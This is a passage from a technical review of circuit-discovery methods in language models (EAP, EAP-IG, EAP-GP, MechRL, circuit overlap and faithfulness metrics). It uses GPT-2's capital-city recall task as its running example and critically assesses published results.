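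Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs but fails to access it in some languages, because attention heads retrieve the wrong information. The correction shows that the model can produce "Washington" from an Italian prompt, but not that the Italian error had only one cause. Toronto is not the capital of Canada, so the model got both the country and the capital wrong, and a mistaken link from Faris to Canada explains only the first error. Factors of 10 and −10 are also very large and could have overridden several problems at once.

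The controls are better for the circuit as a whole. Across many questions, disabling the 50 most important neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while disabling 50 random neurons had almost no effect. Restoring 500 circuit neurons after a full ablation brought accuracy back above 60%, while restoring random ones did not. The comparison would be fairer if the random neurons were as active as the circuit neurons, because most neurons do little on any given prompt, so removing 50 of them should hardly matter.

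To test the claim about attention heads in practice, the researchers retrained only the 40 heads that their method ranked as most important, using 2,000 Japanese examples. Average accuracy across eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, and accuracy also rose in languages not in the training data. But retraining a set labelled "Bottom-100", presumably the 100 lowest-ranked heads, raised average accuracy to 17.6%, about two-thirds of that gain. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on finding the heads that supposedly cause the error.

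## How well does a small set of connections reproduce the capital-city task?

Suppressing Texas or swapping China for Nigeria shows that some part of a model affects which capital it names, but not how much of the model is needed to produce the answer. Circuit studies investigate this by looking for a small set of edges with high faithfulness. Researchers find such a set by ranking the edges by importance, but even GPT-2 small has too many edges to test each one easily.

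### Estimating 32,491 effects at once

The architecture determines the number of edges. Each of a head's three inputs (query, key and value) receives one edge from the token embeddings and one from every head and MLP in the earlier layers, for a total of 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 edges run into the MLPs and 157 into the final output.

Patching these edges one at a time takes about 6.2 million runs for Hanna and colleagues' 190 capital-city prompts. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, has 2,235,025 edges, nearly 70 times as many, and each run takes more compute.

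Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates these effects from a gradient. The gradient records how quickly a loss changes when each number inside the model changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every component's input. EAP multiplies this rate of change by the size of the change that patching would make. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

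score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The loss is minus the logit difference, so a positive score predicts that corrupting the edge would make the model worse at the task. To score every edge, EAP needs one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, plus a forward and a backward pass on the clean one. For 190 prompts, that is 380 forward passes and 190 backward passes.

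This estimate would be exact if the loss changed at a constant rate between the two values. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), Zhang and Wang measured its error for individual heads and neurons. On the five components with the largest true effects, the average error in GPT-2 was 18% of the range of true effects on the IOI task and 44% on Greater-Than, in which the model must choose an end year later than the start year. On factual recall in five other models, it was 42% to 69%. They attribute most of the error to the layers after the patched component, which respond differently to large changes than to small ones.

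### Rome, Paris and a flat gradient

Let the clean prompt be "Rome, the capital of" and the corrupted one "Paris, the capital of". As an invented example, suppose that one edge carries a single number z, which is 4 for Rome and 0 for Paris. With everything else as in the Rome prompt, the logit difference between "Italy" and "France" depends on this number as

M(z) = min(3z, 6)

M rises by 3 for each unit of z until z reaches 2, then stays at 6. Changing z from 4 to 0 lowers M from 6 to 0, so the edge is very important. But the curve is flat at z = 4, so the gradient there is 0. EAP's score is therefore (0 − 4) × 0 = 0, and EAP would rank this edge with those that have no effect.

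Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients, a 2017 method for scoring a neural network's inputs. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at m points on a straight line between the two prompts. If x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, then

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

With m = 5, the points in the example are z = 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient of M is 3 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so its average is 1.2. The loss is −M, so the score is (0 − 4) × (−1.2) = 4.8. The true increase in the loss is 6, and the score approaches 6 as m grows.

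The example simplifies EAP-IG, which blends the two prompts' token embeddings rather than the values on each edge. At k = 2, the model receives a vector that is 40% Rome and 60% Paris, which corresponds to no word, and this one run gives the gradients for all the edges. That keeps the method fast, but the value on a late edge need not move steadily from 4 to 0 as the blend changes, so the average is no longer guaranteed to approach that edge's true effect.

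### How EAP-IG did on capitals

For each task, Hanna and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small with EAP, EAP-IG and direct patching, and built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges from the scores. They hoped to find circuits with at least 85% faithfulness and only 1–2% of the edges, or about 325 to 650.

Simply taking the n highest-scoring edges can leave a component in the circuit whose output leads nowhere. The researchers used a greedy search to avoid this:

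1. Start with only the final output.
2. Among the edges that lead into something already in the circuit, add the one with the largest score, ignoring its sign.
3. Add the component at the other end of that edge, if it is new.
4. Repeat until the circuit has n edges, then remove any component that receives nothing from inside the circuit.

They ignored the sign so that the circuit would also include edges that push the model away from the right answer.

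On Capital-Country, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher in faithfulness than EAP's at every circuit size. On this task, 0.2 corresponds to a change of 2.6 in the logit difference, or a 13-fold change in the odds of the right country over the wrong one. Direct patching, which has no approximation error, did not clearly beat EAP-IG.

The other five tasks gave mixed results. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG scored about 0.1 higher than EAP in small circuits. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP. At 100 and 200 edges, removing the disconnected components left an empty circuit. On hypernymy (naming the category a word belongs to), EAP was only halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 edges.

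Direct patching did better than EAP and EAP-IG on IOI. Its circuits soon passed 0.8, while theirs levelled off at 0.6. It also did better on gender bias, in circuits of up to 500 edges. The IOI gap appeared only when the researchers scored edges by their effect on the logit difference. It disappeared when they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. EAP cannot use this loss because, on the clean prompt, the divergence between the model's output and itself is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is also zero.

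The flat-gradient explanation for EAP-IG's better performance on capitals suggests that its scores are closer to the true effects, but the evidence for this is mixed. Across tasks, its scores correlate better with direct patching than EAP's do, at above 0.8, but its average error is not consistently lower. EAP's ranking of the full list of edges is closer to that of direct patching, and EAP-IG's ranking agrees better only among roughly the top 50 edges. Most edges have little effect, so ranking the top ones correctly may be enough to produce a more faithful circuit.

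A simpler method also weakens the case for averaging gradients along the whole path. Hanna and colleagues averaged the gradients at only the clean and corrupted prompts, and EAP-IG beat this baseline only on subject–verb agreement. In the Rome example, the two gradients average 1.5, which gives the correct score of 6 only because the curve happens to flatten halfway along. If M were min(6z, 6), the baseline would give 12, twice the true effect. Still, most of the gain on capitals seems to come from using the corrupted prompt as well as the clean one.

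### EAP-GP and a path that follows the model

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that a straight path spends too many of its points where the gradient is nearly zero. On an IOI edge, they found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. Their method lets the model choose the path. It starts at the clean input and repeatedly takes a step of length 1 in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted input:

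γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of ‖G(γⱼ) − G(x′)‖²

Here γⱼ is the current point and G is the model's output. EAP-GP then averages the loss gradients at five such points and multiplies the average by the difference between the edge's clean and corrupted values, as EAP-IG does.

That last step loses some of the mathematical justification. On a curved path, integrated gradients should multiply each gradient by the step taken at that point, while EAP-GP multiplies the average by the straight-line difference between the ends. Five steps of length 1 also need not end at the corrupted input. The case for EAP-GP therefore depends on how well its circuits perform. These are its results for capitals in GPT-2 small:

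| Edges kept | Approximate number | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 230 | −0.4% | 52.9% | 65.4% |
| 1.0% | 325 | 13.2% | 75.4% | 82.5% |
| 1.3% | 420 | 21.2% | 82.3% | 90.3% |
| 1.6% | 520 | 30.4% | 86.4% | 91.6% |
| 1.9% | 615 | 35.6% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| 2.2% | 715 | 57.5% | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| 2.5% | 810 | 60.5% | 91.6% | 93.7% |

EAP-GP passes 85% with about 420 edges and EAP-IG with about 520, so both meet the original goal. EAP-GP leads EAP-IG by 12.5 points in the smallest circuits, but by almost nothing in circuits with 1.9% of the edges or more. EAP never comes close to 85%. A circuit that favours neither country scores about 53%. EAP's circuits with up to 615 edges score below that, so they favour the wrong country on average, while EAP-IG's smallest circuit favours neither.

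The same study's figures for all six tasks show how unusual capitals are. With 1.6% of the edges, the scores were:

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-Country | 30.4% | 86.4% | 91.6% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 34.4% | 72.0% | 82.6% |
| Gender bias | 79.6% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Greater-Than | 95.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Hypernymy | 29.6% | 38.6% | 46.2% |
| IOI | 53.1% | 49.7% | 59.9% |

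Replacing EAP with EAP-IG adds 56 points on the capital-city task, more than on any other task. A benchmark with only this task would therefore exaggerate how much integrated gradients help in general.

One detail makes it risky to compare these percentages with those of Hanna and colleagues. For Capital-Country, Zhang and colleagues list baselines of 0.25 on clean prompts and −0.28 on corrupted ones, while the earlier study gives 6.12 and −6.72 for the same model. The smaller numbers look more like differences in probability than in logits. The list also gives a clean "probability difference" of 23.43 for hypernymy, although such a difference cannot exceed 1, so at least some labels must be wrong. The comparison between methods within the study is safer, since all three presumably used the same measure. (The results tables also call the task "Country-Capital", but the prompts, such as "Kabul,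 the capital of", ask for the country.)

Zhang and colleagues did not include the two-gradient baseline in these comparisons, so it is unclear how much of EAP-GP's lead comes from the shape of its path. EAP-GP was also the slowest of the three methods on IOI, taking 232.5 seconds compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP.

EAP-GP also scored highest on the capital-city task in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, with 0.8% of the edges, EAP scored 44.0%, EAP-IG 74.9% and EAP-GP 83.5%. With 3.2%, the scores were 87.1%, 92.0% and 94.2%. But these circuits are still very large. The smallest EAP-IG circuit in the study to pass 85% on this model has 1.6% of its edges, or about 36,000, which is more than GPT-2 small has in total. As models grow, a fixed percentage of edges becomes a much less useful target for finding circuits that people can understand.

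*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, still offers the capital-city task as one of its 16 built-in tasks. It includes all three methods and recommends EAP-IG as the default. *CircuitKIT* also tested the methods on IOI, using circuits made of whole heads and MLPs. All three scored 1.000 when the rest of the model carried corrupted values. When the rest was set to zero, EAP scored 0.883, EAP-IG 0.698 and EAP-GP 0.217. This order is the reverse of what the capital-city results would suggest, though it comes from one test on a different task.

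### A learned search on the reverse task

EAP and its variants start from scratch on every task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, asked whether a neural network could learn to find circuits and apply what it had learned to new tasks. The network begins with the 3,000 highest-scoring edges according to EAP-IG. At each step, it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges out of one component, or stops. It learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward at each step is the change in

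Φ = (1 − k/3000) − 5 · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is the target. Below the target, losing 0.01 of faithfulness costs as much as keeping 150 extra edges.

Khadka trained the network on 12 variants of three tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, and then tested it on seven others. One was Country-Capital, with 20 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is". The starting set of 3,000 edges had a faithfulness of 0.92. Without further training, the network reduced this set to a circuit of 753 edges with a faithfulness of 0.843. After 80 rounds of training on this task, it reduced the set to 650 edges with a faithfulness of 0.892, removing more than three quarters of the edges with a fairly small loss of faithfulness.

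For comparison, Khadka ran EAP-IG's greedy search and ACDC, an older method that removes an edge whenever doing so changes the output by less than a threshold:

| Method | Edges | Faithfulness (KL score) |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 113 | 0.72 |
| MechRL, no further training | 753 | 0.843 |
| MechRL, 80 more rounds | 650 | 0.892 |
| EAP-IG, edges scored by logit difference | 3,000 | 0.89 |
| EAP-IG, edges scored by KL divergence | 3,000 | 0.92 |

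The study tried only three thresholds for ACDC, too few to support Khadka's conclusion that even an edge-by-edge search cannot capture some behaviours. A lower threshold would have kept more edges and probably more of the behaviour. MechRL's circuit is a reasonable compromise between size and faithfulness on this task, but finding it took a lot of computation. Applying the trained network took about 2,400 runs of GPT-2, the 80 extra rounds took roughly 40,000, and the original training took about 600,000.

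Two controls support the circuit that MechRL found without further training. Corrupting it and leaving the rest of the model intact reduced faithfulness to 0.00, as did replacing it with a random set of edges of the same size. The random set is a weak control because it will usually lack the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which Hanna and colleagues found is often crucial. The same number of top-scoring EAP-IG edges is a stronger control. MechRL's circuits were at least as faithful as these on nine of the ten tasks compared, including capitals, so the network did more than copy the ranking it started from.

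### Why 0.89 on one scale is not 0.89 on the other

A faithfulness of 0.892 for MechRL looks very close to the 0.90 that EAP-IG reached with about 615 edges. However, the two numbers measure different things. Hanna and colleagues use the logit difference, which depends only on the right country and one wrong country. Khadka compares the probabilities of all possible next words:

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

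KL is the divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, and KL_cut is the divergence when every edge is corrupted. If the full model gives word i the probability pᵢ and the circuit gives it qᵢ, the usual formula is

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

An invented example shows how far apart the scores can be. The prompt is "The capital of France is", the corrupted prompt asks about Italy, and all words other than the two capitals count as one:

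| | Paris | Rome | Other words | Logit-difference score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every edge corrupted | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Circuit A | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Circuit B | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Circuit A makes Paris 40 times as probable as Rome, just as the full model does, so its logit difference matches the full model's exactly. Its KL score is lower because it makes other words, such as "the", much less likely than the full model does. Circuit B doesn't favor either capital, but its probabilities for other words match the full model's, and its KL score is 0.84. Nothing suggests that MechRL's circuit behaves like circuit B, but a KL score of 0.843 does not rule it out. Reporting how often MechRL's circuit gives the correct capital the higher probability would settle this.

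The studies also differ in the direction of the task, the wording of the prompts and the number of examples, which together can have a large effect. Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG with a KL loss to find a faithful circuit of 300 edges for their own Country-Capital prompts, such as "Albania, whose capital". In the MechRL study, a circuit found with the same scoring method needed 3,000 edges to pass a KL score of 0.9. Most of this apparent tenfold difference could come from the measure and the prompts rather than from how GPT-2 retrieves capitals.

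### Edges without an explanation

All these methods produce a list of edges but no explanation of what each edge does. Khadka says that MechRL automates the search for a circuit, not its interpretation.

The lists also omit token positions, which an explanation would need. Each edge covers every position at once, so an edge from an MLP to a later head doesn't show whether the MLP acted at "Tirana" or at "of". To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to give each position its own edges or patch the listed components one position at a time.

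For six of MechRL's seven test tasks, Khadka could compare the circuits with components that other researchers had identified and named. The circuits contained most or all of these components, such as 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. This is a fairly lenient test, since several hundred edges can touch most of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs. Khadka could not run it for Country-Capital because nobody had published a sparse circuit for the task with its components explained by hand. A later study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Beyond Patching* (2026), describes L8H11 as a head that reads entities' attributes and that the model uses especially strongly for Country-Capital, but describing one head falls far short of explaining how the model gets from France to Paris.

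## Do overlapping circuits show that two tasks share a mechanism?

Researchers can compare the lists of edges GPT-2 uses for two tasks, although a list of edges doesn't explain how the model gets from Tirana to Albania. If GPT-2 uses nearly the same edges to name Tirana when given Albania, it may retrieve both answers in the same way. But the shared edges may only be ones that GPT-2 needs for any prompt.

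### Counting shared parts

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number of parts that appear in at least one of them:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with nothing in common score 0. The parts can be nodes (heads and MLPs) or edges, and the choice matters, as two invented circuits show:

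- **Circuit A:** input → MLP 0, MLP 0 → head 5.1, head 5.1 → MLP 8, MLP 8 → output
- **Circuit B:** input → MLP 0, input → head 5.1, MLP 0 → MLP 8, head 5.1 → head 9.2, MLP 8 → output, head 9.2 → output

All three components of circuit A are also in circuit B, which has four, so the node IoU is 3/4 = 0.75. But the circuits share only two of the eight distinct edges across both, so the edge IoU is 0.25. The output of head 5.1 feeds MLP 8 in circuit A but bypasses it in circuit B.

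IoU also depends on size. If a circuit of 300 edges lies entirely inside one of 1,500, their IoU is only 0.2.

Almost any overlap between real circuits is larger than chance. Two random sets of 300 edges from GPT-2 small would share about three, for an IoU of 0.005. Exceeding chance is a weak test, because every working circuit has to connect the input to the output, and a random set of edges doesn't.

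### Running one task's circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness tests whether the shared parts are the ones that matter. To test another task's circuit on capitals, researchers give the model a capital-city prompt, leave the edges in that circuit alone and corrupt all the others as usual. As Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano explain in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), only the list of edges comes from the other task, while all the values come from prompts about capitals.

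Hanna and colleagues compute the usual normalised faithfulness on the capital task, then divide it by the faithfulness of the capital task's own circuit, so that this circuit scores 1. Unlike IoU, the result can depend on which task's circuit is tested on the other, and important edges count for more than trivial ones.

### From capital to country and back

For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85% faithfulness. The Capital-Country and Country-Capital circuits had an edge IoU of about 0.4, while most pairs of tasks scored between 0.05 and 0.15. If each circuit had 300 edges, an IoU of 0.4 would mean they shared about 171, or 57% of each circuit. The Capital-Country circuit also had high faithfulness on the Country-Capital task, and vice versa.

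Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, repeated the comparison in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The two capital-city tasks had an edge IoU of 0.43, averaged over the models, compared with a median of 0.11 for all pairs. They also formed their own group when the researchers clustered tasks by cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. IOI and two other tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects had a fairly high average IoU of 0.27, but were much less clearly a group by cross-task faithfulness.

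The result for capitals is fairly good evidence of a shared mechanism. The answers are countries in one task and cities in the other, so edges that only make country names more likely could not explain why the circuits work in both directions.

Hanna and colleagues relate this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" does not learn that "B is A". They point out that GPT-2 was probably trained on both "Tirana, the capital of Albania" and "Albania, whose capital, Tirana", and seems to retrieve both facts with similar mechanisms. This is consistent with the reversal curse, because GPT-2 could have learned the two associations separately and stored them in the same MLPs. Edges between whole MLPs would look the same whether the model used one stored association or two.

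### Capitals and gems

In the Hypernymy task, the model should complete "diamonds, and other" with "gems". The circuit for this task has a node IoU of 0.58 with the Capital-Country circuit, which Hanna and colleagues attribute to both tasks requiring the model to retrieve a property of a word. The overlap between their edges is not unusually high. When the researchers tested each circuit on the other task, the Hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit scored only 0.2 on Hypernymy.

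They attribute the asymmetry to the size of the Hypernymy circuit. It is much larger than the others, so running it on another task leaves less of the model corrupted. In the extreme case, a "circuit" containing every edge would perform every task perfectly. The Hypernymy circuit is also moderately faithful on subject–verb agreement and gender bias, which have little to do with retrieving a word's category.

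A circuit's size can't be the only factor in how well it performs other tasks, and which edges it contains evidently matters too. Hanna and colleagues found that in the larger models, the circuit for Entity Tracking, a task about which object is in which box, was large like the Hypernymy circuit but performed other tasks less well.

The scores of 0.61 and 0.2 are also on different scales. On Capital-Country, a circuit that favours neither country already scores 0.52. On Hypernymy, the clean and corrupted scores are differences in probability of 0.21 and −0.07, so a neutral circuit scores 0.07/0.28 = 0.25. Dividing by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit, which is at least 0.85, raises both neutral points slightly:

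| Circuit | Tested on | Score | Score of a neutral circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Capital-Country | 0.61 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Capital-Country | Hypernymy | 0.20 | 0.25–0.29 |

With only the Hypernymy circuit intact, GPT-2's average logit difference on capitals is therefore between 0 and 1.1, compared with 6.12 for the full model. On average, the right country scores only slightly higher than the wrong one, if at all. The circuit still has a large effect, since the corrupted model scores −6.72, but a faithfulness score of 0.61 greatly overstates how well it names countries. The asymmetry between the two circuits is real but smaller than their faithfulness scores suggest. The capital circuit covers between 68% and 80% of the distance from the corrupted score to the neutral point on Hypernymy, while the Hypernymy circuit covers all of that distance on capitals.

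*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives two possible explanations for transfer that works in only one direction. One mechanism may include the other, or two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. The Hypernymy circuit could contain a general way of retrieving a word's properties that is also used for capitals, or it could just be large enough to include many of the edges used in the capital task. One could test this by running an equally large circuit from an unrelated task on the capital prompts. If that circuit also scored about 0.6, the Hypernymy result would not be evidence of a shared way of retrieving facts.

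### Why a correlation of 0.86 is not enough

Across all task pairs, cross-task faithfulness correlates with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. In a linear fit, node overlap alone accounts for 74% of the variation in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap doesn't improve the fit. Counting shared nodes might therefore be a way to estimate cross-task faithfulness with less compute than running the circuits.

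Hanna and colleagues advise against inferring a shared mechanism from circuit overlap. Most task pairs have little overlap and near-zero cross-task faithfulness, while closely related tasks, such as different versions of Greater-Than, score high on both. These two extremes can produce a high correlation between overlap and faithfulness even if overlap predicts little about the pairs in between.

Capitals and Hypernymy are an intermediate case. When each task's circuit is tested on the other task, the scores are 0.61 and 0.2. IoU is symmetric, so any prediction based on it alone must be the same in both directions. The best single prediction is the average, 0.405, which is off by about 0.2 each time. Two versions of Greater-Than have a similar node IoU, 0.64, yet each version's circuit works well on the other version.

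A directional measure of overlap helps only partly. Recall, the share of one circuit's parts that another circuit contains, reflects that the large Hypernymy circuit covers many smaller ones, but it also makes Hypernymy and Greater-Than look much more similar than their cross-task faithfulness suggests.

The deeper problem is that counting shared parts treats all parts as equally important. For IOI, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the manually found circuit had 0% faithfulness. On subject–verb agreement, an EAP circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the direct-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it performed far worse, probably because it lacked the crucial edge from the input to MLP 0.

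### Grouping tasks by their gradients

*Beyond Patching* introduced a different way to compare tasks, spectral circuit analysis. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind EAP-GP), wanted to avoid corrupted prompts, because the choice of corruption affects which circuit a method finds. They use paraphrases instead:

1. Take 100 prompts for a task and write five paraphrases of each, such as "According to encyclopedia sources, Ashgabat, the capital of".
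2. For each paraphrase, compute how the task's loss would change with small changes to the model's weights. Average these gradients over the five paraphrases, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel out.
3. In each layer, separately for the heads and the MLP, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the averaged gradients' squared length.
4. Give each head or MLP matrix a high score if it accounts for a large share of those directions and if the gradients in its layer are consistent across prompts.

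The method dispenses with corrupted prompts but not with wrong answers, because the loss for capitals still compares the right country with another one.

To compare two tasks, s and t, the researchers look at one head's directions in each. If the columns of Uₛ and Uₜ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, and rₛ and rₜ are their numbers, then

overlap = ‖UₛᵀUₜ‖² / min(rₛ, rₜ)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With one direction per task at an angle of 30 degrees, the overlap is cos²(30°) = 0.75. The measure ignores signs, so it is also 1 if two tasks have exactly opposite gradients. In that case, every change to the head's weights that helps one task would hurt the other.

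The researchers then clustered twelve tasks in GPT-2 small by their spectral similarity. Ten fell into four families: numeric comparison, subject–verb agreement, gender and factual recall. IOI and a task about coloured objects fell outside these families.

The factual-recall family has two tasks. In the one the study calls Country-Capital, the model names the country that completes a prompt such as "Ashgabat, the capital of", so Capital-Country would be a more accurate name. In Person-Country, the model names a famous person's country of citizenship.

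"Factual recall" may be too broad a name for this pair, because both tasks have countries as answers. At a late head, the gradient depends partly on which words count as correct, so two tasks with the same kind of answer may have similar gradients even if the model finds the answers differently. A third task, naming a person's profession, also requires the model to recall a fact, but it clustered with the gender tasks. "Naming a country" describes the pair better, and fits the finding of Christ and colleagues that linear maps often extract a broad property such as "the country of X". Adding the reverse task, naming a country's capital, would show whether the tasks cluster by the geographical fact or by the type of answer.

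### Shared early heads and specialised late heads

Zhang and colleagues next sorted individual heads and MLP matrices by whether they contributed to most tasks, one family of tasks, or a single task. The procedure took the families as input, so finding a head for each family does not independently confirm that the families exist.

In GPT-2 small, nine heads in layers 0 to 2 qualified as universal. The researchers restricted the residual stream to directions associated with those heads and measured the rise in the logit difference, which they call lift. Lift ranged from 0.86 to 4.51 across all twelve tasks. The researchers associate these heads with general functions such as tracking positions and repeated text. Heads with narrower roles were in layers 7 to 11. For example, L9H1 and L10H7 together produced lifts of 0.32 and 0.40 on the two numeric tasks.

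Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads but does not show this division between early and late layers. No head in its first five layers received a label, and its universal set was mainly in layers 9 and 10. That set raised Gender Bias by 0.96, less than the 2.12 from 22 random components. The early shared heads may therefore be specific to GPT-2 small.

### Is L8H11 specific to capitals?

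Head L8H11 is the one component in the set labelled specific to the capital task. The lifts suggest a less specific role:

| Set in GPT-2 small | Components listed | Capital-Country | Person-Country | Gender Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 9 | 1.47 | 1.25 | 4.51 |
| Factual-recall family | 1 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Specific to capitals (L8H11) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

L8H11 has a slightly larger positive effect on Gender Bias, a task in which the model chooses between "he" and "she", than on the capital task. It looks specialised for capitals mainly because the researchers emphasise z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations an effect lies from the average for equally large random sets of components. A high z-score shows that an effect is unusual, but not that it is large. The head's z-score is 46 on capitals and 18 on Gender Bias. Since its effects on the two tasks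 are almost equal, the effects of random components must vary more on Gender Bias.

Raw lifts are also an imperfect way to compare L8H11's role across tasks, because Gender Bias responds strongly to many sets of heads. L8H11's lift is 27% of the lift from the nine universal heads on capitals, 22% on Person-Country and 9% on Gender Bias. The head is more involved in naming countries than in choosing pronouns, but it is not specific to capitals. Despite the label in their table, Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their text, describing it as a head that reads attributes of entities.

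The text describes the factual-recall set as two heads, with z-scores of 119 on Person-Country and 67.6 on capitals, but the table lists one component. The appendix does not name the members or explain the difference. The text also says that L8H11 has the highest z-score on capitals, at 46, which would be false if a single head in the set scored 67.6, so two heads are more likely. But the table's sizes differ for other sets too. The IOI set has seven members in the text and six in the table, and a set for subject–verb agreement has four in the appendix and two in the table.

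The appendix's check of the classification thresholds doesn't help with L8H11. It includes only the numeric and agreement families, and with the default thresholds it labels no component as specific to one task.

The labels are even less reliable in Pythia-160M. The component assigned to the factual-recall family had almost no effect on either task. L9H4, which was labeled as specific to Person-Country, raised the score on that task by 0.39 and on the capital task by 0.30. Both models give stronger evidence that one or two heads can support both ways of asking for a country, regardless of how the procedure labels them.

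### What would count as a shared mechanism?

Components can be important to two tasks because they are important to nearly every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. When they used EAP-IG to select heads and MLPs, the circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. That is almost the same as the 0.58 for capitals and Hypernymy in GPT-2 small, although the models and the methods for building circuits differed.

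They then set each task's circuit to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different method of selecting components, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the shared components were MLPs. Hanna and colleagues also found that every circuit they compared included every MLP, and they call these MLPs a "backbone" that runs through the whole model.

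Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of larger parts, but they varied from one example to the next. With EAP-IG, neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 3.9% of any one example's circuit.

Node overlap supports only the claim that two tasks use some of the same parts. Edge overlap is somewhat stronger evidence because it also compares the connections, but it still counts trivial and essential edges equally. Low overlap doesn't prove that two mechanisms are separate either. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few important edges may support several tasks, which would let two circuits perform each other's tasks despite sharing few edges.

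Cross-task faithfulness is the best evidence of the three for a shared mechanism, provided it is high in both directions and clearly above the score of a neutral circuit. The circuits should also be no larger than necessary. When Kisako and colleagues replaced fixed-size circuits in Qwen3-8B with the smallest circuits that were at least 85% faithful, cross-task faithfulness fell, especially for circuits that convert arithmetic expressions between digits and words. The two capital-city tasks come closest to meeting these conditions, while Capital-Country and Hypernymy do not.

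Even for the two capital-city tasks, the evidence shows that the same edges are enough for both, not that they perform the same computation in both. One could test this by transferring activations between the tasks, as well as lists of edges. For example, a shared head's output from "Albania, whose capital" could replace its output in "Brasilia, the capital of". The answer should move towards "Tirana" if the head carries the result of a look-up, and towards "Albania" if it carries only the country's name. The reverse experiment would insert the head's output from "Tirana, the capital of" into "Brazil, whose capital". If the head performs the same computation in both tasks, the answer should again move towards the look-up result (now "Albania") or again towards the name in the source prompt (now "Tirana").

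## Would another method, dataset or test give the same circuit?

Anyone who looks for a circuit has to choose prompts, a search method and a way to test the result. Most research on how much these choices matter uses tasks other than sentiment and capital cities, mainly IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and the copying of repeated text. Its findings apply to the Tirana prompt only as far as the tasks are alike.

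One reason for the gap is that the capital-city dataset is small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used about 10,000 examples per task to test how stable circuits are. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who defended DAS.) They kept three of Hanna and colleagues' six tasks and dropped the others, including Capital-Country with its 190 prompts, for having too few examples.

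### The same circuit under different ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed only the test applied to the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The original researchers had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, and had done the same for the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit did not use them. In that test, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

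Miller and colleagues varied three parts of the test:

- **The unit.** Switching from ablating whole heads to ablating single edges raised the score substantially.
- **The replacement value.** Values from another prompt gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for heads.
- **The positions.** Ablating the rest of the model at every position, without regard to where the circuit used each part, lowered the score.

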